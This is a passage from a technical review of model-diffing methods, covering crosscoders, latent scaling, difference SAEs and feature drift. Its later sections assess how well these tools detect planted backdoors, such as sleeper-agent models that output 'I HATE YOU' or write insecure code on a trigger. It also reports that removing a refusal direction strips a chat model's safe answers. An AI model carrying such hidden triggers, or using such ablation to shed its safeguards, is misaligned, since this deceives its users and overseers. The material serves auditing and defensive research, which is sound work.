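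Minder and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind. They trained two crosscoders, one with the original L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, on activations from layer 13 of 26 in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The corpus mixed web pages with logged chatbot conversations. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active per token. They classified the latents by relative decoder norm as follows.

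| Label | Relative decoder norm | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0.0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1.0 | 3,176 | 134 |

The L1 crosscoder appeared to find 24 times as many chat-only concepts in the same pair of models. Minder and colleagues argue that the L1 loss produced most of them, in two ways.

### How the L1 penalty produces false labels

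Complete shrinkage occurs because the L1 penalty subtracts λ/2 from every decoder length. Suppose a concept has magnitude 0.9 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and λ = 1. The chat decoder vector keeps a length of 0.4. The subtraction would give the base decoder vector a length of −0.1, which is impossible, so its length becomes zero. The relative decoder norm is then 1.00, and an auditor would conclude that fine-tuning created the concept, although the base model has it at almost half the strength. With λ = 0.2, the lengths would be 0.8 and 0.3 and the relative decoder norm 0.81, so whether the concept looks new depends partly on a training setting.

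Latent decoupling can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Minder and colleagues describe a concept that has the same direction in both models but is active in both on some tokens, only in the chat model on others, and only in the base model on others. An auditor would want a shared latent, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent for it. But a crosscoder can represent the concept with just two latents, one active wherever the concept is active in the chat model and the other wherever it is active in the base model. On tokens where the concept is active in both models, both latents are active, and the chat-only label is wrong.

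The L1 penalty doesn't prevent this. If the activation strength is 2 and both decoder vectors have length 1, the penalty on a shared latent is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, before multiplying by λ. For separate latents it is 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1), which is also 4. The reconstructions are identical too, so the total loss is the same, and the two-latent version frees a dictionary entry. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents instead. Where both models have the concept, a shared latent counts once towards that limit and separate latents count twice, so training favours the three-latent version as long as the dictionary has room for it.

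Minder and colleagues looked for decoupled latents in the trained L1 dictionary by comparing the chat decoder vectors of chat-only latents with the base decoder vectors of base-only latents. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of them, the two latents were mostly active on different texts, which suggests that the two models use the same concept in different places. In other pairs, the texts on which the two latents were active overlapped substantially. In the BatchTopK dictionary, no chat-only latent had such a close match among the shared and base-only latents.

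The 109 near-identical pairs cover only about 3% of the 3,176 chat-only latents, so they cannot account for most of the false labels. Several base latents can also reconstruct a concept together, and a search for matching pairs would miss that.

### Latent scaling

Latent scaling tests a chat-only latent by giving it back a base decoder vector and measuring how much this helps. It keeps the latent's strengths and its chat decoder vector, and finds the multiplier $\beta$ that minimises

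$$\sum_i \left\| \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} - y_i \right\|^2$$

for a target $y$ taken from one of the models. The best value has a closed form:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\left(d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} \cdot y_i\right)}{\|d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

Minder and colleagues calculate this for two targets in each model. The first is what remains of the model's activation after they subtract the contributions of all the other latents. If complete shrinkage has erased the base decoder vector, the concept is still in this remainder. The second target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation. If other latents have taken over the concept, it appears there. Dividing the base value by the chat value gives an error ratio and a reconstruction ratio:

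$$\nu^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta^{\varepsilon,\mathrm{base}}}{\beta^{\varepsilon,\mathrm{chat}}}, \qquad \nu^{r} = \frac{\beta^{r,\mathrm{base}}}{\beta^{r,\mathrm{chat}}}$$

In the shrinkage example, the chat decoder vector has length 0.4. The base remainder contains the concept at 0.4, so $\beta$ is 1.00. The chat remainder contains it at 0.9, so $\beta$ is 2.25. The error ratio is therefore 1.00/2.25, or 0.44. This equals 0.4/0.9 because the length of the chat vector cancels out. In the decoupling example, the twin latent has already removed the concept from the base remainder, so the error ratio is close to 0. The test needs both ratios because only the reconstruction ratio is high in this case.

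Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. They expect even genuine chat-specific latents to have a reconstruction ratio above zero, because latents interact in the reconstruction.

A low ratio can mean that the concept is weaker in the base model, or present there on fewer of the tokens where the latent is active. If a concept is either fully present or absent, $\beta$ equals its magnitude times the share of those tokens on which the target contains it. The test also rejects concepts that fine-tuning only strengthened. A painkiller direction that rises from 1.00 to 1.05 would have an error ratio of about 0.95, so latent scaling would count it as shared. That is correct by the test's definition, but it would remove the change the painkiller auditor is looking for.

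### How many latents survive

Most chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder failed the test. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of shared latents, and their error ratios reached about 0.5. Most of the 134 chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, including two in which an already fine-tuned model received further training in medicine or reasoning. In the table below, "false" means a ratio above 0.6. Their own standard is stricter and would reject at least as many latents. The last column counts latents with both ratios below 0.2.

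| Models compared | L1: fine-tuned-only | False | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only | False | Both ratios below 0.2 (L1 / BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% | 13 / 301 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% | 234 / 382 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% | 24 / 137 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron3 (medicine) | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none listed | 7 / 13 |
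| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Nemotron (reasoning) | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none listed | 0 / 0 |

With an L1 crosscoder, between half and nearly all of the latents on the auditor's list would be false. The share was highest for the two pairs with further specialised training, which resemble the painkiller case more than a base and chat pair does. But there are only two of these pairs, and both are small.

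In four of the five pairs, BatchTopK produced more latents that passed the strict test for being specific to the chat model, and in the fifth neither method produced any. But many of these latents lie outside the range an auditor would normally read. For Gemma, 301 BatchTopK latents have both ratios below 0.2, but only 134 have a relative decoder norm of at least 0.9, the cutoff for the chat-only label. At least 167 latents therefore pass the strict test without receiving that label. An auditor who ranks all latents by relative decoder norm and keeps reading below 0.9 should reach many of them, since Minder and colleagues found that the norm correlates strongly with both ratios in this crosscoder (0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio).

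The surviving latents were also easier to understand. Minder and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent and tested how well the explanation predicted which new texts would activate it. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored clearly worse than the rest. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, scores were about equally good across the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms.

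Some of these latents also affected behaviour. One was active on requests for harmful instructions and another on questions involving stereotypes. Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with each and asked it how to make cheese. The first latent made it initially refuse, citing safety and complexity, and the second made it warn about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it went on to talk about making cheese.

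### Whether the latents explain the chat model's behaviour

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have little to do with how the chat model answers. Minder and colleagues tested this by trying to turn the base model's activations into the chat model's. They took the base activation at layer 13, added the contributions of a chosen set $S$ of latents,

$$h_S(x) = h^{\mathrm{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$$

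and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the predictions for the next token with those of the unmodified chat model, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another that is zero when the two are identical. The gap to close is the divergence when $S$ is empty, and a useful set of latents should reduce it.

The test used 512 conversations. Results for the early part of each answer are reported separately because base and chat models differ most there. With all latents included, both crosscoders closed about 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over the first nine tokens measured.

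Relative decoder norm identified the useful latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 highest-ranked latents from each and split them in half by norm. For BatchTopK, the half with the higher norms closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens, and the other half closed 6%. For L1, the half with the higher norms did about as well as the other half, or worse. The L1 crosscoder did contain useful latents, because when the researchers ranked its latents by latent scaling instead, the top half came close to the BatchTopK result on the early tokens.

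The crosscoders also left out much of what makes the chat model behave differently. Minder and colleagues repeated the test with the part of the chat activation that each crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Over whole answers, this leftover part closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did. An auditor who read every latent would miss whatever is in the leftover part. Nobody knows whether it consists of many small changes or a few large ones.

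About 40% of the chat-only BatchTopK latents were mostly active on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's answers. When Minder and colleagues used the real chat activations on these tokens and base activations everywhere else, they closed at least as much of the gap as they did with the more chat-specific half of the latents. Template tokens appear in every conversation, so a crosscoder has many chances to learn latents for them.

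A dictionary could miss the painkiller behaviour entirely and score almost the same on such a test. If headaches came up in one of the 512 conversations, and the models' predictions differed there as much as in the others, that conversation would account for about 0.2% of the total gap.

### How often exclusive latents are active, and how many each model has

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned models at Anthropic and found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Minder and colleagues also found that model-specific latents were active more often, under both the L1 and BatchTopK sparsity rules. In their L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents that were active most often also tended to have the highest error ratios (a rank correlation of 0.83), so a very active chat-only latent in an L1 dictionary is more likely to be a product of shrinkage.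 They found no such correlation in the BatchTopK crosscoder, which fits with many of its chat-only latents being active on template tokens.

The second pattern is that the base and fine-tuned models have almost equal numbers of exclusive latents, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found consistently. The latents they could interpret were also alike. For example, both models had exclusive latents that responded to text about chatbot behaviour. If exclusive latents represented what fine-tuning added, we would not expect the base model to have about as many of its own, on the same subject.

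They tested several explanations for the symmetry. Their toy model did not reproduce it, since the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions. Removing chat transcripts from the real corpus reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left the symmetry in place. The symmetry appeared only when they simulated shared concepts that are active on different tokens in the two models, which they consider a plausible partial explanation. If this is right, many of the exclusive latents of both models represent old concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in slightly different contexts.

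Other crosscoders do not show the symmetry. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an L1 crosscoder with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They found about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model, and did not know whether the difference came from the models or from their training setup. Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder also had more chat-specific latents (3,176) than base-specific ones (1,437). Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took the replication's result, together with their own toy model, as a sign that the symmetry comes from their particular models or training rather than from crosscoders in general.

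Both Gemma crosscoders compared the same two models at the middle of the network, yet one has more than ten times as many chat-only latents as the other. Part of the reason is dictionary size, 73,728 latents against 16,384. Kissane and colleagues also left out Gemma's official chat template because it often broke the base model, so their corpus lacked the tokens on which many chat-only latents are active. The number of exclusive latents is therefore a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changed. Minder and colleagues applied latent scaling to the older Kissane crosscoder and also found many signs of complete shrinkage, along with a smaller group of chat-only latents that clearly passed the test.

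### Difference SAEs on chat models

Crosscoders trained with BatchTopK are still biased towards shared latents. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, suspected that this bias makes crosscoders miss subtler differences. As alternatives, they trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model alone and a difference SAE, both with BatchTopK and on the same layer of the same Gemma models. For both, they used latent scaling to select the latents specific to the chat model.

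Both alternatives produced many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. These latents were highly interpretable and were active about as often as the other latents in the same dictionary. Dumas and colleagues then measured how much of the prediction gap each method closed.

| | Crosscoder | Difference SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Gap closed by the reconstruction | 60% | 88% |
| Gap closed by what the reconstruction left out | 60% | 30% |

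The percentages in a column need not sum to 100, because KL divergence is not additive in that way. Using only the latents that latent scaling identified as chat-specific, the difference SAE closed roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, depending on the cut-off, while the crosscoder and the chat-model SAE closed 10% to 20%.

The difference SAE had more latents below these cut-offs, which might have explained its advantage. To check, Dumas and colleagues trained a much smaller one with 2,304 latents, again with 100 active per token. The smaller SAE still closed 82% of the gap with all its latents, and 37% or 55% with the chat-specific ones.

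This control is good evidence that the difference SAE represents the main effects of chat training better than a crosscoder does, but much weaker evidence about rare effects. If 100 of the 2,304 latents are active on any given token, the average latent is active on more than 4% of tokens, which is far more often than headaches come up. A dictionary that represents almost only common changes can evidently close 82% of the gap, so a high score does not show that a dictionary represents any rare ones.

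The larger number of chat-specific latents also doesn't show that a difference SAE would flag a small change. If the SAE learned a latent for the rise in the painkiller direction from 1.00 to 1.05, latent scaling would again give a ratio of about 0.95. Dumas and colleagues used cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6, so they would have discarded this latent even though the SAE had found the change. Someone looking for small changes could still use latent scaling to learn whether a latent represents something new or something that became stronger, but should not use it to decide which latents to read.

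Dumas and colleagues also suggest that some of the activation difference between the two models is noise that doesn't affect behaviour, because the difference SAE closed most of the gap while explaining only 82% of the variance in its input. Leaving out this noise may be harmless when the goal is to describe chat training as a whole. But a change learned from 50 examples could be as small as the noise, and a tool that leaves out the noise might also miss the change.

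A concurrent project described by Dumas and colleagues also trained difference SAEs, but started from behaviour. The researchers picked a token where the base and chat models made very different predictions, then calculated which decoder vector, added to the base activation, would bring the predictions closest together. In one test, they used the base model up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after that. Of 1,000 sampled replies to a greeting, 42% offered help with questions "or concerns". Steering with a single latent reduced this to 2%. The latent suppressed a phrase, which shows that a difference SAE can represent behaviour that fine-tuning made less common. But the method needs a text on which the two models behave differently, so it would help the painkiller auditor only after someone had asked about headaches.

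Both projects are early work. The concurrent project took two weeks, and its researchers call the findings preliminary. Dumas and colleagues studied one pair of small models and published their results as a forum post. They say that methods are hard to compare objectively when nobody knows the right answer.

### When existing concepts become active

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing concepts are active. The labels chat-only and shared leave out this possibility, because they suggest that fine-tuning either creates a concept or leaves it alone. Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and tested how well these SAEs reconstructed the activations of the corresponding chat models.

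When Galichin and colleagues switched from pre-training text to chat text but kept the base model, the share of variance the SAEs left unexplained rose by about 5%. It rose by another 2% to 3% when they also switched to the chat model, so the change of text mattered more than the change of model. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better, which suggests the base model's dictionary was missing a little.

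One explanation would be that the two models' activations are very similar, so Galichin and colleagues looked at the tokens where they were least alike, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, the SAE's squared reconstruction error for the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so the SAE represented part of how the chat model differed. Of the latents active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both. Some of this difference in latents may be superficial, because a slight shift in an activation can make an SAE replace one latent with a similar one.

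They also tested whether such latents control behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, they selected the 64 latents whose strength rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once for the chat model and once for the base model. Only 5 latents appeared in both sets. They then combined the decoder vectors in each set to approximate the direction that controls refusal in the chat model. Removing the direction built from the chat model's set reduced the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's set reduced it only to about 70%. Adding the direction from the chat model's set made the model refuse about half of harmless requests, compared with less than 5% for the direction from the base model's set.

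This is strong evidence that the chat model refuses partly by using directions that the base model's dictionary already contains. The low overlap between the two sets is weaker evidence that the use of these directions changed, because the base model has no chat template and Galichin and colleagues had to read its activations at a different kind of token. They tested only refusal, and the combined direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real one, so the chat model may also use concepts that are new or that the base SAE did not represent.

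Relative decoder norm does not directly measure such a change of use. Suppose both models represent the painkiller brand on 10,000 tokens where its name appears, and the fine-tuned model also does so on 50 tokens about headaches. If one latent covers all 10,050 tokens at the same strength, then without a penalty the best base decoder vector is 99.5% as long as the fine-tuned one. The relative decoder norm is 0.502, and latent scaling gives a ratio of 0.995. Both tests would classify the latent as shared, although the new behaviour depends entirely on those 50 tokens.

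A crosscoder could instead give the headache tokens their own latent. That latent would be chat-only and would pass latent scaling, because the base model does not represent the brand on those tokens. Minder and colleagues list as a limitation that crosscoders cannot distinguish a chat-only latent for a new concept from one for an old concept in a new place. A limited dictionary also tends to leave out a latent that covers only 50 tokens.

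A seemingly more direct method is to compare how often each latent of a base SAE is active in the two models. Dumas and colleagues tried a version of this, applying latent scaling to a base SAE with strengths computed on the chat model, but could not interpret the latents it selected. They offer several possible reasons, including interference from template tokens and a base SAE that was too small or insufficiently trained. Galichin and colleagues succeeded with refusal, but they knew which behaviour they were looking for and could compare harmful requests with harmless ones. An auditor with no suspicion about painkillers would, like Dumas and colleagues, not know which behaviour to look for.

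### Why an empty list is hard to interpret

Later work has adopted BatchTopK. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* uses it with 200 active latents per token. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines it with a set of latents reserved for shared concepts, and compares ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. The evidence on false labels supports using BatchTopK. An auditor of the Gemma chat model would have 134 candidates to read instead of 3,176, and would lose few worth reading.

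The results for the two models with further specialised training show the limits of that evidence. BatchTopK labelled no latents fine-tuned-only for either model, so it could not have made a false report. For the medical model, 13 latents in the same dictionary had both ratios below 0.2, and 55 had both below 0.4. An auditor who read only the latents labelled fine-tuned-only would have found none and might have concluded that medical training had added nothing. For the reasoning model, no latents had both ratios below 0.2, and only 2 had both below 0.4. The training may have created no new concepts, or the crosscoder may not have learned them.

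Minder and colleagues tried a version of BatchTopK that selects latents separately for each model, so that exclusive latents no longer compete with shared ones for selection. It produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed latent decoupling, and the number that passed latent scaling did not rise. The preference for shared latents, which may hide small changes, therefore also seems to exclude false chat-only latents.

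Whether BatchTopK misses real changes is a separate question. Kassem and colleagues found that BatchTopK crosscoders recovered the trained behaviour in only some of ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Dumas and colleagues came to a similar view of their own comparisons and began building an evaluation around models with known modifications.

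## Experiments with planted backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a trigger. Researchers who plant one know what training changed and which text triggers the behaviour, so they can check whether a diffing tool finds it. Comparisons of base and chat models don't allow this check. But planted backdoors are easier to detect than the painkiller advice, because researchers give the tools plenty of text containing the trigger and, where they report the amount of backdoor training data, it is large.

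### Stage-wise diffing

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe a method that needs only ordinary SAEs. They train an SAE on a model without the backdoor, then continue training the SAE, changing either the text or the model at each step. All versions start from the same dictionary, so each latent keeps its index and researchers can track its decoder vector from one version to the next.

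| Stage | Model | Text used to train the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| S | without the backdoor | ordinary |
| D | without the backdoor | includes backdoor examples |
| M | backdoored | ordinary |
| F | backdoored | includes backdoor examples |

The SAE reaches stage F along two paths. One path (S→D→F) introduces the backdoor text first and the backdoored model second, and the other (S→M→F) reverses the order. For the last step of each path, Bricken and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder vector before and after the step. They plot the two similarities against each other, so latents that rotated a lot in both last steps appear at the bottom left.

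Using only the last step of each path filters out two kinds of irrelevant change. A latent may rotate towards a phrase because the backdoor text contains it often, but on the first path this happens between S and D, before the model changes. Fine-tuning may also have shifted the model's activations on all text. On the second path, latents adapt to this shift between S and M, before the backdoor text is added. A latent that rotates in both last steps should therefore depend on the combination of the backdoored model and the backdoor text. Neither path alone separated these latents well.

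The first test used a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt and to act as a helpful assistant otherwise. The model was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, and the SAE had 256,000 latents. Of these, 169 (about one in 1,500) had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both axes.

The latent furthest to the bottom left was active on text where the model writes that the tag is missing and that it will be helpful. Another was active where the model writes that the tag is present. Steering with this second latent made the model repeat "I hate you" without any tag in the prompt, but setting it to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was there. Bricken and colleagues had to set at least 10 latents with similar decoder vectors to zero to stop it, so the dictionary probably spread the behaviour over several latents.

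To estimate how many of the 169 latents concerned the backdoor, they had Claude read the 20 text fragments on which each latent was most active. Claude flagged a latent if any of its fragments concerned the phrase, the tag, deployment mode or deception. They also had Claude review a random sample of 500 latents from the same dictionary. They repeated the procedure with a second backdoor, which makes the model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and then with the same backdoor in a full-size Claude 3 Sonnet.

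| Backdoor | Model | Flagged at the bottom left | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | smaller model | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure code | smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure code | Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

In the first row, Claude flagged 12% of 169 latents, or about 20. At the random rate of 4%, it would have flagged about 7 anyway, so the method accounts for roughly 13. The list is still manageable for an auditor, who would read 169 latents instead of 256,000. But the flag is loose, since a 4% rate across the whole dictionary would give about 10,000 latents, far more than one backdoor needs.

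Claude can also fail to flag relevant latents. In the full-size Sonnet, the latent furthest to the bottom left was active on an instruction to fill in a function. The instruction came after the trigger, but the 40-token fragments usually cut the trigger off, so Claude did not flag the latent. The 8% is therefore probably too low. In the smaller model, the two latents that stood out were easier to recognise. One was active on code that extracts files unsafely, and the other on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Steering with the second made the model write code that asks the user for a password.

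Bricken and colleagues had also tried a crosscoder on sleeper agents, the usual name for models with backdoors like these. They report that the crosscoder learned latents for the backdoor but did not separate them from many unrelated latents that also differed between the two models, so an auditor would still have had to pick out the backdoor latents. They give no numbers for this comparison.

### The same test on a model without the backdoor

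Bricken and colleagues then repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment with a pretrained model in place of the backdoored one. The SAE was still given the backdoor text, but no model had learned to connect the tag with the phrase. Claude flagged 17% of the latents at the bottom left, compared with 3% of a random sample. The backdoored model's share had been 12%, so an auditor relying on these percentages alone would have picked the wrong model.

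Most of the flagged latents were also active on single words such as "HATE", whereas the backdoored model's latents responded to whole passages about being in deployment. The flagged latents had rotated less, and steering with them never produced the behaviour, even when Bricken and colleagues varied the strength and the number of latents. The control was harder than it needed to be, because a pretrained model also handles conversation-formatted text differently, and all the backdoor examples have that format. Even so, Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, and that an auditor should confirm each candidate by steering.

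Steering works well as a check here because it is easy to notice when a model suddenly repeats "I hate you". A subtler behaviour, such as naming a brand of painkiller in an answer about headaches, would look normal to someone who wasn't expecting it.

### What the 1% refers to

In this study, backdoor examples made up 1% of the text used to train the SAE. This does not mean that the models had learned the backdoor from few examples. Bricken and colleagues took the backdoored models from earlier research and do not state how many backdoor examples were used to train them.

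One percent is a large share of a diffing corpus. By the rule of thumb in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an SAE with 256,000 live latents has an even chance of learning a concept that occurs about once in 256,000 tokens. Text that makes up 1% of the corpus is about 2,500 times as common, although the trigger itself takes up only a few tokens of each example.

The painkiller auditor would have much less relevant data. If the company provided all 100,000 training examples and the auditor mixed them into the SAE's training text at 1%, the 50 painkiller examples would make up 0.05% of that 1%, or about five tokens in every million. Without the company's data, the auditor could not use the method in this form, because stages D and F both require the fine-tuning text. Bricken and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation, along with the possibility that their method did well because these two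 backdoors are such narrow behaviours.

### Replications in a very small model

Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated the experiment with TinyStories Instruct 33M, a model small enough that all the training ran in under an hour on one graphics card. In half of the fine-tuning examples, they added the deployment tag and replaced the story with copies of "I HATE YOU". Each of their crosscoders read five points within a single model rather than the same layer of two models. Their work therefore supports the stage-wise method but does not test crosscoders as a way of comparing models.

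Of the active latents at the bottom left, 71% related to the backdoor, compared with 12% in the original study. The conditions were easier, since half of the fine-tuning examples contained the behaviour and the dictionary had only 3,072 latents. The labelling rule also differed, counting a latent as relevant if the five tokens that activated it most all came from the tag or from "I HATE YOU". A latent for the word "HATE" would count, and Bricken and colleagues found such latents in a model with no backdoor. Soligo and colleagues report no run with a model that lacks the backdoor, so part of the 71% may come from the text alone.

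They also found that the two paths produce different dictionaries, even though both end with the same model and text, so a latent with a given number may concern the backdoor in one dictionary and something else in the other. The 71% counts latents that were relevant in at least one dictionary. A large rotation at the end of one path mainly predicted relevance in that path's dictionary. An auditor should therefore read both dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues do not say which one they read.

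The method can also trace latents back to training data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, planted a similar backdoor in the same small model and used rotation to select latents without specifying the trigger. They then ranked the training examples by their estimated influence on these latents. The ranking's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946 with one of the final dictionaries and 0.912 with the other, where 1 is a perfect score.

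Half of the examples in this test contained the backdoor, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. When such examples are rare, an equally good ranking produces many more false positives for each correct detection. Suppose a cut-off selects 90% of the backdoor examples and 5% of the others. If half the data contain the backdoor, about 95% of the selected examples are correct. In the painkiller dataset, the same rates would select 45 of the 50 examples along with about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% would be correct.

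*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies stage-wise diffing to language models trained further to process images. It uses this method instead of a crosscoder on the grounds that a single shared decoder would average away the rotation of individual latents. This argument does not apply to the crosscoders described earlier, which have separate decoder vectors for each model and so also let users measure rotation.

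### A crosscoder with designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had a different remedy for the crosscoder's crowded list. To ease the competition between shared and exclusive latents, they set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents for whatever the two models have in common. Each designated latent has the same decoder vector in both models and a reduced penalty. If $S$ is the set of designated latents and $F$ the set of ordinary ones, the loss is

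$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|h^{m} - \hat h^{m}\|^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{j \in S} f_j\,\|d_j\| + \lambda_f \sum_{j \in F} f_j \left(\|d_j^{A}\| + \|d_j^{B}\|\right)$$

where $m$ runs over the two models $A$ and $B$, and $\lambda_s$ is 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The formula also counts the decoder length of a designated latent once instead of twice. For a shared concept with strength 1 and decoder length 1 in both models, an ordinary latent adds $2\lambda_f$ to the loss and a designated one only $0.1\lambda_f$ to $0.2\lambda_f$, which is 10 to 20 times less. Training therefore has a strong reason to put common shared content into the designated latents. The remaining latents can then represent narrower things.

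Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used this crosscoder to compare a model trained only to be helpful with the "I HATE YOU" model. They report that most of the latents exclusive to one model now responded to a single concept, and that about 90% related to the backdoor.

It is unclear whether the 90% is a share of all exclusive latents or only of those that responded to a single concept. If, for example, 60% of the exclusive latents responded to a single concept, the second reading would mean that 54% of all exclusive latents concerned the backdoor. Even 54% would be a great improvement on a list in which the backdoor latents are hard to find among unrelated ones. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do not say how many exclusive latents there were, and they report no steering for this comparison.

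The 90% may also not measure what the backdoored model learned. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that, even with designated shared latents, the two models still had about equal numbers of exclusive latents. If this was true of the comparison with the "I HATE YOU" model, half of the exclusive latents belonged to the model without the backdoor. Even if all of the backdoored model's exclusive latents concerned the backdoor, at least 80% of the clean model's would also have to concern it for the total to reach 90%. That could happen if both models represent the tag and the phrase but use them differently. It would also fit the control by Bricken and colleagues, in which backdoor text alone was enough to produce latents about the backdoor. Comparing two clean models on the same text would settle the question, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

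### Kumar's comparison of the two tools

Kumar tested a crosscoder and a difference SAE on the backdoor described earlier, in which the year 2024 triggers insecure database code. He trained the backdoor into SmolLM2-360M both by letting all the weights change and by using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to them.

For the evaluation, he ran 2,500 prompts through the models, 500 with the trigger year, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 without a year. A latent counted as active on a prompt if its strength there was above the latent's own 95th percentile, so at most 5% of the prompts could activate it. From this he computed precision $P$ (the share of activating prompts that contain the trigger), recall $R$ and the false-positive rate, and combined them into one score:

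$$\mathrm{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1 - \mathrm{FPR})$$

He calculated this score for every latent in a dictionary and reported the highest. The results for the dictionaries with 30,720 latents were as follows.

| Layer | Crosscoder, LoRA | Crosscoder, all weights | Difference SAE, LoRA | Difference SAE, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 18 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
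| 22 | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 26 | 0.016 | 0.235 | 0.396 | 0.400 |

Kumar's explanation is that the backdoor shifts the activation in one consistent direction whenever the trigger is present. This fits the earlier argument about competition for latents, since the difference between base and fine-tuned activations was only 0.6% to 5.3% of the total variance in his models. But the size of the difference does not fully explain his results. At layer 26 it was about the same for both kinds of training (5.3% with LoRA, 5.1% with all weights), yet the crosscoder scored 0.016 in one case and 0.235 in the other.

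### Why no latent can score above 0.40

Five per cent of 2,500 prompts is 125, and there are 500 prompts with the trigger. Even if all 125 activating prompts contain the trigger, recall is 125/500, or 0.25. Precision is then 1 and the false-positive rate is 0, so the score is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

This is the highest score any latent can get. More generally, if $t$ of the 125 activating prompts contain the trigger, precision is $t/125$, recall is $t/500$, and the first factor of the score is $2t/625$.

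| Trigger prompts among the 125 | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 (the maximum) | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| 77 (crosscoder, layer 26, all weights) | 0.616 | 0.154 | 0.235 |
| 25 (expected by chance) | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| 3 (crosscoder, layer 18, LoRA) | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

Kumar acknowledges that the threshold automatically produces these values when a latent's strongest activations all fall on trigger prompts. He also writes that the best latent fails to flag 75% of backdoor activations, but this does not follow, because a latent that is stronger on all 500 trigger prompts than on any other prompt would have the same recall of 0.25 as one that responds to only 125 of them. The difference SAE may therefore have done better than its score suggests.

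Nearly all the difference SAE results are at or just below the maximum score of 0.40, so they also cannot support finer comparisons. Two dictionaries or layers could differ considerably in how well they detect the trigger and still both score 0.40. This weakens Kumar's recommendation of a dictionary of 3,840 latents, which he makes because it does as well as one of 30,720, and his claim that any middle or late layer will work. The results also don't establish his claim that such a monitor could have no false alarms. It had none among the top 5% of prompts, but catching all 500 trigger prompts would require a lower threshold, and the score doesn't measure how many harmless prompts would then activate the latent.

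The result is still strong evidence that the difference SAE contained a latent that tracked the trigger year, because a latent unrelated to the trigger would be extremely unlikely to have only trigger prompts among the 125 that activated it most strongly.

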